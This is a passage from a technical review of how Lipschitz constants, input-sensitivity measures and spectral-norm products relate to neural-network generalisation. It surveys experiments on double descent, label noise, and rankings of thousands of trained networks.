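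Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same effect in real images. On CIFAR-10, they projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the variation between them. Ordinary networks still classified the projected images well, although the differences were far too small for a robust network to use. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably raised robust accuracy. They also trained networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. These networks could fit the training images robustly and still do much worse on test images, so even a global Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself prevent overfitting.

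## The view that sensitivity near the data is what tracks test error

A network's global Lipschitz constant may depend on inputs that look nothing like real data, so some researchers measure sensitivity only at or near the data points. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* by comparing the functions $x$ and $x^3\sin x$. Over the whole real line, the first has Lipschitz constant 1 and the second has no finite constant. But between −0.01 and 0.01, the second function never exceeds about $10^{-8}$ and is practically flat, while the first still has slope 1. If all the data lie in that interval, the global constants rank the functions' sensitivity in the wrong order.

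### Jacobian norms across thousands of networks

Novak and colleagues convert a network's scores into class probabilities with the softmax function. They then compute the Jacobian $J$ of these probabilities at each test image and average its Frobenius norm over the test set, which requires the images but not their labels. If we add random noise of variance $\epsilon$ to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about $\epsilon\|J\|_F^2$. The Frobenius norm therefore measures sensitivity averaged over directions, whereas the operator norm measures it in the worst direction.

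One study covered more than 335,000 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with widths from 1 to 65,536, depths from 2 to 65, five activation functions and five optimisers. The comparison included only networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, about 2,100 for each data set. Among these, networks with lower Jacobian norms had smaller generalisation gaps. A smaller experiment that included two more image data sets found the same relationship.

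They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. The generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm were both smaller with true labels than with random ones, with randomly shifted and flipped training images than without, with ReLU than with a saturating activation, and with small batches than with the full training set. Both networks in each pair had the same width and depth, so these cannot explain the results. The changed setting could still affect the gap and the norm separately.

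Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of a 20-layer MNIST network along an ellipse through three training images and found that it dropped sharply near each image. The norm stayed roughly uniform along random ellipses far from the data. Their paper, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, covers only fully connected networks, but *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the comparison of sensitivity with test loss to convolutional networks.

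### Sensitivity or confidence

Novak and colleagues then asked whether the Jacobian norm at a single test image predicts the network's loss on that image. Let $p$ be the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the slopes of the raw scores are similar everywhere, the sensitivity of $p$ to the input is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The norm is therefore about as small for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer. In the experiments, the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

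The factor $p(1-p)$ also means that part of the correlation between the Jacobian norm and the gap may reflect confidence rather than smoothness. If two networks have equally steep scores, the one that is less certain about the test images will have the higher Jacobian norm, and it will probably make more mistakes too. Novak and colleagues tried the Jacobian of the raw scores, which lacks this factor, and found it less predictive. Measures based on the gradient of the loss have a similar problem. *Neural Expansion* (2026) proves that the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has length at most $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$, so the loss hardly responds to the input wherever the network is confident and right.

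Khromov and Singh measured the norm of the Jacobian of the raw scores at individual images, using a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Misclassified images had high norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between norm and loss was only 0.03. Even if average sensitivity ranks networks well by test error, sensitivity at a single image may be of little use for predicting whether the network misclassifies it.

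### How close the local measure comes to the worst case

An average over data points could be far below the steepest slope at real inputs. Khromov and Singh therefore took the largest operator norm of the Jacobian over the training set. This is a lower bound on the effective Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope in the region around the data. Their upper bound is the product bound. The question is which bound is closer to the effective constant.

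They tested this with two-dimensional inputs, where one can search the whole region. They drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters in a square of side 10 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified every point correctly. The lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. They estimated the true value from the steepest slope among a million points spread across the square, which was 144.2. Searching a square twice as wide gave the same figure. The lower bound was 6% below this estimate, and the upper bound was 2.7 times the estimate.

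The lower bound came so close because the network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay next to those boundaries, as they must when clusters overlap. With well-separated classes, the network could be steepest in the empty space between them, and the slope at every training point might be smaller.

A dense search is impossible for real images, so Khromov and Singh looked for steeper slopes at other plausible inputs. In six convolutional networks, adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 training images raised the lower bound by at most about 4%, and in three of the six they lowered it. For a residual network trained on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms at the averaged images were higher than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high.

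The upper bound was very loose in large networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, it was already about $10^{27}$ before training on ImageNet and ended up about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, mainly because the looseness multiplies with every layer. Khromov and Singh computed the lower bound on 200,000 of the 1.2 million training images, since using them all would have taken almost as much computation as training the network again. In a smaller residual network, samples of this size gave a value about 10% too low on average, which is negligible beside 40 orders of magnitude. These checks support the lower bound as an estimate of the effective constant, but none of them covered the rest of the input space.

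### Double descent

When researchers train networks of increasing width on the same data, test error often peaks at the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Parameter counts cannot explain this double descent, because they only rise. Khromov and Singh found that Lipschitz bounds follow the same pattern as test error. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, with its labels merged into 20 classes, the lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant and the average Jacobian norm all rose with width up to the threshold and then fell, as the test loss did. In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, the lower bound had the following values:

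| Width | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm on training images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 634 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,000 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,000 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,000 | 106 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the highest value occurs where the number of parameters is close to the number of images. A network of that size has few ways to fit all the images, and its output may have to change sharply to do so. A much larger network has many ways, some of them smooth. This agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, under which a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. The law only limits how smooth a network can be, whereas these experiments show that ordinary training finds smoother solutions in larger networks.

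Khromov and Singh also offer a theoretical reason why the test loss should follow. Suppose we train the same network many times from different starting weights. With squared error, the average test loss is the error of the averaged network (the bias) plus the spread of the individual networks around it (the variance). In their experiment the bias hardly changed with width, and the variance produced the peak. They prove that the variance is at most

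$$3\,(A^2 + B^2)\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \text{a constant},$$

where $A$ is the Lipschitz constant of the averaged network and $B^2$ is the mean squared constant of the individual ones. The constant term measures how much the networks disagree when the input is zero. If they roughly agree there and none of them changes quickly, they cannot disagree much elsewhere. The bound was far above the measured variance, and it works in only one direction, since networks with large constants may still agree with one another.

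Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, reached the same finding independently. They measured the root mean square of the Jacobian's operator norm over the training images, for convolutional and residual networks trained with up to 20% wrong labels. They used a fixed learning rate and left out batch normalisation and weight decay to isolate the effect of width. This sensitivity peaked near the interpolation threshold in every case. It also peaked there when they measured it on test images or random noise, which suggests the larger networks are smoother well beyond their training data.

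The product bound had the same peak in both studies, so double descent does not show that the local measure is better than the global one. In very wide fully connected networks, Khromov and Singh also saw the product bound and the test loss start to rise again together. Their small experiment with a penalty on the largest Jacobian norm on the training set is better evidence for the local measure, because the test loss improved although the product bound hardly changed.

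### Why training might keep sensitivity low

Gamba and colleagues trace low sensitivity to the way the output depends on the weights. The first layer computes $W_1x$ plus a fixed vector. Let $g$ be the gradient of one of the network's outputs with respect to this result. The gradient with respect to the weights $W_1$ then has length $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most $\|W_1\|_2\,\|g\|$. It follows that

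$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|.$$

If small changes in the weights barely affect the output, small changes in the input must also barely affect it, unless the norm of the first layer's weights is large compared with the norm of the input.

Sensitivity to the weights is in turn related to the total curvature of the loss, which is the sum of its second derivatives with respect to each weight. If a network with one output fits every training label exactly under squared error (with the usual factor of one half), the total curvature equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. A flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, then implies low sensitivity to the input. Gamba and colleagues proved a related bound for the gradient of the loss near a minimum and found that the total curvature peaked at the interpolation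 threshold.

The training algorithm affects which minima are reachable. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle only where the largest curvature is at most $2/\eta$, so a learning rate of 0.1 rules out minima with a curvature above 20. At sharper minima, each step overshoots by more than the last. The noise from small batches also rules out minima where the curvature varies greatly between examples.

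The second factor Gamba and colleagues identify is distance from the starting weights. An untrained network usually has small weights and is almost constant, so its weights must move for it to become steep. In almost all layers, the distance travelled relative to the initial weights peaked at the interpolation threshold. Larger networks fitted the data in fewer passes and moved less. Khromov and Singh derive a similar bound, in which the Lipschitz constant can grow at most in proportion to the length of the path the weights take.

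These measurements compare networks of different widths, so width could affect curvature, distance and sensitivity separately. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) came closer to a causal test by changing how they trained a single architecture. They penalised steep slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, which steers training towards flatter regions. Networks trained with a stronger penalty were less sensitive to their inputs.

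### Geometric complexity

Dherin and colleagues measured sensitivity by what they call geometric complexity, the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the raw scores over a training set $D$:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2.$$

For a linear network, geometric complexity is the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises. In a network with $k$ outputs and more inputs than outputs, it is at most $k$ times the squared Lipschitz constant. A small Lipschitz constant therefore ensures low geometric complexity, but a network can have low geometric complexity and a very large Lipschitz constant if its steep regions contain no training data.

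This suggests that controlling layer norms could help by reducing sensitivity at the data, even when the bound it puts on the global constant is too large to matter. Dherin and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty and found that geometric complexity fell as the penalty grew. Weight decay had the same effect. The experiment does not show that the reduction in geometric complexity improves accuracy.

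Like the Lipschitz constant, geometric complexity depends on the scale of the scores, so Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024) normalise it by the margin in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*. Their bound on the generalisation error grows with this normalised quantity. They examined the bound on a residual network trained with true labels and with random labels.

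More recent work applies the measure to network design and questions whether a single number is enough. *On residual network depth* (2025) shows that the geometric complexity of a residual network is approximately that of a simpler base model plus a term proportional to $\lambda$, a factor that scales the residual branches, so a designer could influence sensitivity at the data without capping any weights. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) points out that the average over training points only estimates the corresponding quantity for the whole input space, which is intractable to compute for a large network. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) finds that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity in some image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, while in Barlow Twins it is spread evenly across directions. The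 paper hypothesises that an encoder needs many sensitive directions to represent how the parts of a scene combine. If so, reducing sensitivity in every direction could remove useful information.

### Where local sensitivity and test error part

Early in training, sensitivity rises while test error falls. An untrained network classifies no better than chance, and it has to become steeper to fit the data. In one of Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training. Gamba and colleagues found that test error fell rapidly as sensitivity began to grow. Later, in networks near the interpolation threshold, sensitivity kept rising and test error rose with it. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) plots test error against Bartlett and colleagues' spectral complexity as it grows during training. On each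 curve, test error is lowest at an intermediate value of spectral complexity.

The loss function also affects the Lipschitz bound. Networks trained with squared error had slightly lower bounds than networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Squared error is lowest when the scores are exactly 0 or 1, while cross-entropy keeps falling as the differences between scores grow. Converting the cross-entropy network's scores to probabilities greatly reduced its constant, so much of the difference comes from the scale of the scores rather than the quality of the predictions.

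Changing the optimiser had a larger effect. Adam produced much higher bounds than plain stochastic gradient descent, even when each network had trained to convergence, and it also moved the weights further during training. Khromov and Singh connect this with earlier reports that Adam's solutions generalise worse, but they did not compare the test errors of these networks.

Depth has no consistent effect on sensitivity. In Khromov and Singh's networks, going from two to five hidden layers increased the lower bound about sixfold. In Sokolić and colleagues' MNIST experiment, which fixed the length of each neuron's weight vector, sensitivity on the training images fell with depth.

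A more serious problem is that sensitivity can rise when a network gets more clean training data. Khromov and Singh trained the same fully connected network on between 100 and 4,000 examples of a small synthetic data set. Over that range, the lower bound grew roughly fourfold, in proportion to $n^{0.37}$, and the product bound roughly sevenfold, in proportion to $n^{0.53}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. More data normally reduces both test error and the generalisation gap, so a comparison across training sets of different sizes would show higher sensitivity alongside lower test error.

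Generalisation bounds divide by $\sqrt{n}$, which partly corrects for this. After the division, the lower bound falls, though only slowly, as $n^{-0.13}$, while the product bound still rises very slightly. The local measure is therefore less open to Nagarajan and Kolter's objection that norm-based bounds grow with the training set.

### Label noise and the network that outputs zero

Sensitivity need not rise steadily as more of the training labels become random. Khromov and Singh explain why with a thought experiment in which each input is a number, labelled 1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. Suppose there are 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, so that neighbours are 0.002 apart. If random labelling gives two neighbours opposite signs, a network that fits both exactly needs a slope of at least $2/0.002 = 1{,}000$.

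A network that is too small to memorise the labels minimises squared error by predicting the average label for each input. If half the labels are random, the average is 0.5 on the positive side and −0.5 on the negative side, so the network learns a smaller step than it would with clean labels. If all the labels are random, the average is zero everywhere, so the network learns to output zero for every input. Its Lipschitz constant is then zero, the lowest possible value, even though it cannot distinguish the two sides.

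Khromov and Singh therefore predicted that sensitivity would rise with label noise while the network could still memorise the labels, and fall once it no longer could. They trained convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10, with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled, and found this pattern. In wider networks, sensitivity began to fall at higher noise levels. The largest networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did, so a smooth fit does not show that the labels are related to the images.

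The falling part of the curve is evidence against sensitivity as a predictor of test error, but less clear evidence against it as a predictor of the generalisation gap. A network that outputs zero has almost no gap, like any constant classifier, and a network at the start of training has almost none either. Novak and colleagues avoided both cases by comparing only networks that fitted their training data. Their result does not extend to networks that noise, early stopping or a strict cap on the weights has kept from fitting fully.

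Dherin and colleagues, by contrast, found that geometric complexity simply decreased as they added label noise, which they treat as a regulariser that acts during training. Timing may explain the disagreement. Khromov and Singh trained for between 1,000 and 20,000 passes through the data, long enough for a network to memorise wrong labels. In their weight decay experiment, Dherin and colleagues measured each network when its test accuracy was highest, which usually comes before memorisation. If they did the same with label noise, their networks were still at the stage where the best prediction is an average.

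### Whether large networks are already smooth enough

Khromov and Singh suggest that implicit smoothing may explain why explicit Lipschitz constraints have had a "relatively muted practical impact". If making a network larger already lowers its sensitivity, a cap on the weights has less sensitivity left to remove. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) provides some support from small networks. It proves that a decaying learning rate limits the Lipschitz constant, but in its experiments networks trained at a constant rate were about as smooth.

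Khromov and Singh also repeated a double-descent experiment with caps on the spectral norms of the layers. The caps reduced the peak in both the Lipschitz bounds and the test loss. This is expected under implicit smoothing, because ordinary training leaves networks least smooth near the interpolation threshold.

If networks far past the interpolation threshold are already implicitly smoothed, a spectral cap should add little to them. The results of Gouk and colleagues fit this idea only in part. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the cap helped the wide residual network less than VGG19, but the residual network was already much more accurate, so it had less room to improve. On the small training sets of SINS-10, the cap helped the residual network more than the VGG-style one, even though having so few images put the residual network further past the threshold than on CIFAR. Either the smoothing that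 comes with size is too weak when data are scarce, or the cap helped for a reason other than smoothness, such as its effect on the learning rate.

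## The sceptical view: rankings of thousands of trained networks

Most of the evidence for Lipschitz-based measures comes from comparisons that vary only a few things, such as the width of the network or the share of wrong labels. In practice, people also choose the depth, learning rate, dropout level and more, and a useful measure should rank networks correctly whichever of these changes. Jiang and colleagues tested this on thousands of networks and found that the product of spectral norms usually ranked them in the wrong order.

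### How to score a ranking

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, $\tau$, scores a generalisation measure by comparing networks two at a time. A pair counts as an agreement if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and as a disagreement if it has the smaller gap. The score is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

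$\tau$ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for an exactly reversed one, and about 0 for random guesses. It depends only on the order, so a bound hundreds of times too large can still score 1. This makes $\tau$ a fair test of the claim that vacuous bounds can rank networks.

A measure can also score well for a trivial reason. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, deeper networks nearly always had smaller generalisation gaps. A measure that ranked networks only by depth, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362, but it would not predict the effect of dropout or the learning rate.

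Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculate $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting. They average $\tau$ over the groups in which only depth varies to get a score for depth, and do the same for every other setting. $\Psi$ is the mean of these scores. The depth-only measure has a $\Psi$ of just 0.11, because only one of the seven settings can contribute to its score.

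An example with four networks shows how the two scores come apart.

| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shallow | low | 20 | 8 |
| B | shallow | high | 18 | 9 |
| C | deep | low | 12 | 3 |
| D | deep | high | 10 | 4 |

Four of the six pairs compare a shallow network with a deep one, and the measure orders all four correctly. It gets the other two, A–B and C–D, wrong, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$, which looks like modest success. The measure scores 1 on the pairs where only the depth changes (A–C and B–D) and −1 on those where only the learning rate changes (A–B and C–D), so the average, $\Psi$, is 0. The overall $\tau$ is higher because it also counts A–D and B–C, where both settings change and the large effect of depth hides the mistake about the learning rate.

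### A negative correlation on all seven settings

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven settings and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. Five repeats and a further set trained on photographs of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000. They calculated about 40 measures for these networks.

They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01 and discarded the fewer than 5% that never reached it. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Almost all the remaining networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, so ranking them by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test error.

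To measure the norms, they calculated the singular values of each convolution itself, rather than those of its filter coefficients reshaped into a matrix. Every network used batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of doubling the weights of the convolution before it. They merged each normalisation layer into that convolution, so doubling the weights does not change the measured norm either.

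The table gives the correlation with the gap for three measures. As a benchmark, the last column gives the score of the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The input-gradient norm measures local sensitivity, and its scores are averages over the five repeats.

| Setting varied | Product of spectral norms | Product of Frobenius norms | Input-gradient norm | True gap plus noise |
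|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.464 | 0.440 | 0.524 | 0.380 |
| Dropout | −0.724 | −0.199 | 0.263 | 0.657 |
| Learning rate | −0.722 | 0.538 | 0.054 | 0.536 |
| Depth | −0.909 | −0.909 | 0.624 | 0.717 |
| Optimiser | −0.197 | 0.321 | 0.089 | 0.374 |
| Weight decay | −0.142 | 0.731 | 0.597 | 0.388 |
| Width | −0.218 | −0.101 | 0.205 | 0.360 |
| Average ($\Psi$) | −0.482 | 0.117 | 0.337 | 0.487 |
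| All pairs ($\tau$) | −0.559 | −0.297 | 0.384 | 0.714 |

The product of spectral norms has a negative score in every row. Its score of −0.909 for depth means that it ordered about 95% of those pairs wrongly. Its average score is −0.482, compared with 0.487 for the benchmark. By this score, always predicting that the network with the larger product generalises better would have worked about as well as ranking networks by their generalisation gaps, each known with an error of around two points.

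$\Psi$ stayed negative when the product was combined with the other ingredients of the theoretical bounds. Dividing the product by the margin changed $\Psi$ only to −0.456. A complete spectral bound for convolutional networks, including the correction factor, gave −0.434 with zero reference matrices and −0.508 with the initial weights as references. The product gave −0.404 on the house numbers, and −0.365 on CIFAR-10 when training stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1.

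The input-gradient norm did much better, with positive scores for all seven settings, although those for the learning rate and the optimiser were close to zero. The learning-rate score was negative on the house numbers (−0.229) and when training stopped earlier (−0.250). These results support the view that sensitivity near the data is a better guide than a bound on the whole network. The best guide, with a $\Psi$ of 0.516, was a measure of sharpness based on how much one can change each weight, relative to its size, before the training error reaches 10%.

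Jiang and colleagues also used conditional mutual information, which ignores whether a measure rises or falls with the generalisation gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, it shows how much knowing which of two networks has the larger value of the measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap, once some of the settings are known. The complete spectral bound with zero references scored 0.219 with no settings known and 0.081 with the depth known, so it contains information about the gap, but most of that information comes from depth.

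### Why a larger product went with a smaller gap

Depth accounts for about 27% of the negative average, more than any other setting. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 convolutional layers. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the products of the norms would be 128, about 8,000 and about 34 million. The deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps, so any quantity that grows with the number of layers will rank them in the wrong order. The number of parameters and the product of the norms both scored −0.909 for depth.

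Jiang and colleagues also combined the same spectral norms by multiplying the geometric mean of their squares by the number of layers. This reversed the correlation for depth, which rose to +0.909. The scores for the other six settings did not change, because the number of layers is constant within those groups. This raised $\Psi$ to −0.223 and the overall $\tau$ to 0.102.

For the rescaled measure to fall as depth increased from 7 to 25 layers, the mean squared norm of the layers had to drop by more than 72%. The score for depth therefore reflects multiplication by the number of layers more than whether the layers of good networks stretch their inputs less.

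The other six scores are harder to dismiss. Dropout, high learning rates and small batches make training noisier and tend to narrow the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues found that this noise is also associated with larger norms, and they suggest that dropout is at least partly responsible for the growth. Plausibly, a network training under heavy noise needs more steps to reach the target loss, and its weights travel further. The data for dropout fit this explanation, since smaller gaps were correlated with more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 (−0.861) and with a greater distance from the initial weights (−0.833).

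For the learning rate, the product of Frobenius norms scored 0.538, while the product of spectral norms scored −0.722. The Frobenius norm depends on all the singular values of a matrix, and the spectral norm only on the largest. The overall size of the weights therefore tended to fall at higher learning rates while the largest singular value tended to rise, so a few directions came to dominate each matrix.

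The ratio of the squared Frobenius norm to the squared spectral norm, summed over the layers, measures this concentration. It scored 0.744 for the learning rate and 0.665 for weight decay. The same sum appears in the correction factor of Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. When either setting varies, the correction factor tends to change in the same direction as the generalisation gap, but the product of spectral norms has a larger, opposite effect on the bound.

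The product's score of −0.218 for width is weaker evidence than its scores for dropout and depth, because networks of different widths had such similar generalisation gaps that even the noisy benchmark scored only 0.360. The networks were small by current standards and all classified images, but among them the result held across two data sets and two stopping points and varied little between repeats.

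### Averages that hide failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) accepts ranking many networks but objects to averaging the scores. It argues that if a theory explains generalisation, it should predict the effect of every change within its scope. A measure that is right for 95 changes and always wrong for five has a good average, which hides the five cases that could show what is wrong with the theory.

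They compared pairs of configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each configuration, which gives 100 pairs of networks for each comparison. A measure's sign-error is the share of these pairs that it orders wrongly, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. A coin flip would score 0.5. They discarded comparisons in which the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. A measure's robust error is its worst sign-error over the remaining comparisons.

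They scored 24 measures in this way, on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or Street View House Numbers. They varied the learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and data set. Every measure had a robust error of 1, which means there was at least one change whose effect it predicted wrongly for every combination of seeds.

The failures differed from setting to setting:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data narrows the gap. Some based on Frobenius norms failed, mainly for shallow, narrow networks, because the norms grew faster than the bound's division by the sample size could offset.
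- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One based on noise in the weights worked well for a change from 3 to 4 layers and failed completely for a change from 4 to 5.
- **Width.** Of 4,000 comparisons, only 328 had a difference in gap larger than the noise, and every measure had a robust error close to 1 on those.
- **Learning rate.** Measures based on norms did better than the others.

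The last result supports norms, but not necessarily spectral norms. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, the Frobenius product mostly predicted the effect of the learning rate correctly, while the spectral product mostly got it wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues cite the product of spectral norms as an example of a measure that performed poorly on average in both studies. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later one did, so dropout cannot be the only reason the product performed poorly.

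With so many comparisons, a single odd one is enough to give a measure the maximum worst-case error. The result of 1 for all 24 measures is therefore strong evidence that none of them completely explains generalisation, but weaker evidence against using one to choose between networks, since a measure can be useful without being right in every case. The worst-case score also doesn't separate good measures from bad ones, which is why Dziugaite and colleagues also report the full distribution of errors.

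### Equal accuracy with very different norms

A third way to test a measure is to make small changes to training that hardly affect test error, and check whether the measure also stays about the same. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) call a measure fragile if such changes greatly alter its value or trend, and they argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile.

One of their scores, the spread, is the median difference in the natural logarithm of the measure over all pairs of networks whose test errors are within one percentage point of each other. A spread of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between two such networks. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with two optimisers, seven learning rates, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives the median over the six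 combinations of architecture and dataset.

| Measure | Spread | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms | 0.135 | 1.14 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| Spectral norms, rescaled for depth | 0.857 | 2.4 |
| Spectral distance from the initial weights | 1.371 | 3.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | $10^{28}$ |

For the product, the factor ranged from about 38 in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to more than $10^{82}$ in the 121-layer DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST. Random seeds do not explain this, since the median was 73.8 when Zhang and Louis compared networks with different training settings and subtracted the spread between seeds.

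Most of the enormous factor comes from multiplying over many layers. After the depth rescaling that Jiang and colleagues used, the typical difference is a factor of 2.4. That is an ordinary amount of instability, though still more than the inverse margin varies.

Whether a spectral measure rises or falls during training can also depend on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and continued training after it had fitted every training image. The spectral distance from the initial weights kept rising with Adam but slowly fell with stochastic gradient descent and momentum. The test errors of the two networks followed similar paths.

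A stable measure can still be a poor one. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, but in the study of Jiang and colleagues it correlated negatively with the generalisation gap. A good measure can also differ between networks with the same test error. Such networks can differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in the input, and a correct Lipschitz constant would then differ too. But a difference in sensitivity is unlikely to explain a typical factor of $10^{28}$.

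### Two training schedules with one predictor

Zhang and Louis also prove that the weight norms of a scale-invariant network can grow without changing what the network computes. In such a network, multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number $c$ leaves the output unchanged. Normalisation layers make many modern networks approximately scale-invariant.

If the weights of such a network are $c$ times larger, each step of gradient descent is $c^2$ times smaller relative to the weights, for the same reason that capping the weights before batch normalisation makes the steps larger. Multiplying the learning rate by $c^2$ cancels this effect.

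The theorem applies this at every step. Suppose one run uses a fixed learning rate $\eta_0$ and a fixed weight decay, and has weights $\theta_t$ after $t$ steps. A second run uses the growing learning rate

$$\tilde\eta_t = \eta_0\,\alpha^{-2t-1}$$

for a suitable $\alpha$ below 1, together with a matching schedule for the weight decay. Its weights are then $\tilde\theta_t = \alpha^{-t}\theta_t$, so the two runs produce the same function at every step. With $\alpha = 0.9999$, the weights of the second run are about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. In a network with ten such layers, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is larger by a factor of about $10^{43}$, and every prediction is identical.

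In experiments on MNIST, Zhang and Louis confirmed that the test error barely changed while PAC-Bayesian measures and the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude. The path norm sums the squared products of weights along every path through the network. The effect on the spectral product follows from the theorem, because every layer grows by the same factor.

The theorem is a decisive objection to any measure that uses the raw weights of a normalised network. It does not apply to the Lipschitz constant itself, which is a property of the function and so is the same in both runs. It also does not apply to the norms used by Jiang and colleagues, because merging the normalisation layers into the convolutions removes the arbitrary scale. The negative correlations for these norms must therefore have another cause.

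### Rankings on corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, asked whether the same measures work when the test images are of poorer quality than the training images. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two altered versions of its test set, one with common corruptions and the other with sequences of small perturbations. Both versions keep the original objects and labels.

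They used the scores of Jiang and colleagues and the sign-errors of Dziugaite and colleagues, along with a test closer to practice. In this test, they chose the network that a given measure ranked best in a pool of trained networks, without looking at the altered images. They then checked how far its accuracy on those images fell below its training accuracy.

Measures of sharpness and of the input gradient were among the best at choosing a network. Nakai and colleagues do not single out norm and margin measures, the family that includes spectral norms, as useful on altered images. They also found that success on clean test images did not reliably carry over to corrupted ones. The leading families of measures performed similarly in their study, and their order depended on the architecture.

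The good result for input gradients makes sense, because a network that responds weakly to small changes in its input should cope better with many kinds of image noise. It supports local sensitivity as a predictor of robustness, but only indirectly as a predictor of accuracy on clean images. Choosing the network with the smallest gap can also favour one that is less accurate on both the original and the altered images. Nakai and colleagues limited this problem in their main analysis by considering only networks with a loss of at most 0.01 on the original data, but they did not fix that threshold in advance, and they describe the rankings as exploratory.

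### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues made a theoretical case for the sceptical view. They proved that when a network is large enough to fit arbitrary labels, no bound calculated from the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every possible source of data. As Zhang and Louis point out, this result concerns how tight a bound can be, not how well it ranks networks.

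Suppose a network has fitted 50,000 training images in ten classes. In one possible world, the network predicts the correct label for every other image, so its test error is close to zero. In another, every image has a random label and the training labels match those in the first world by chance, so the test error is about 90%. The training set and the network are identical in the two worlds, so any bound calculated from them has the same value in both and must be far from the true test error in at least one.

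All bounds based only on norms and margins are of this type, including the spectral bounds. Gastpar and colleagues also considered bounds that take the learning algorithm into account. They proved that if an algorithm learns some kinds of data well, no such bound for it can be tight on all kinds.

This rules out a universal formula, but a bound could still be tight on the data people actually use. A theory that relies on special properties of photographs does not have to work on random labels. The theorem also does not cover how a measure ranks networks, so it cannot explain why the spectral product ranks them backwards.

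### Following one network through training

Studies still report positive correlations between norm products and the generalisation gap, some of them from much weaker designs. A 2025 study plots the gap against a product of norms over successive epochs (passes through the training data) for neural ordinary differential equations, which replace a stack of layers with an equation that transforms the input continuously. The gap and the norm product rise together, consistent with the study's bound.

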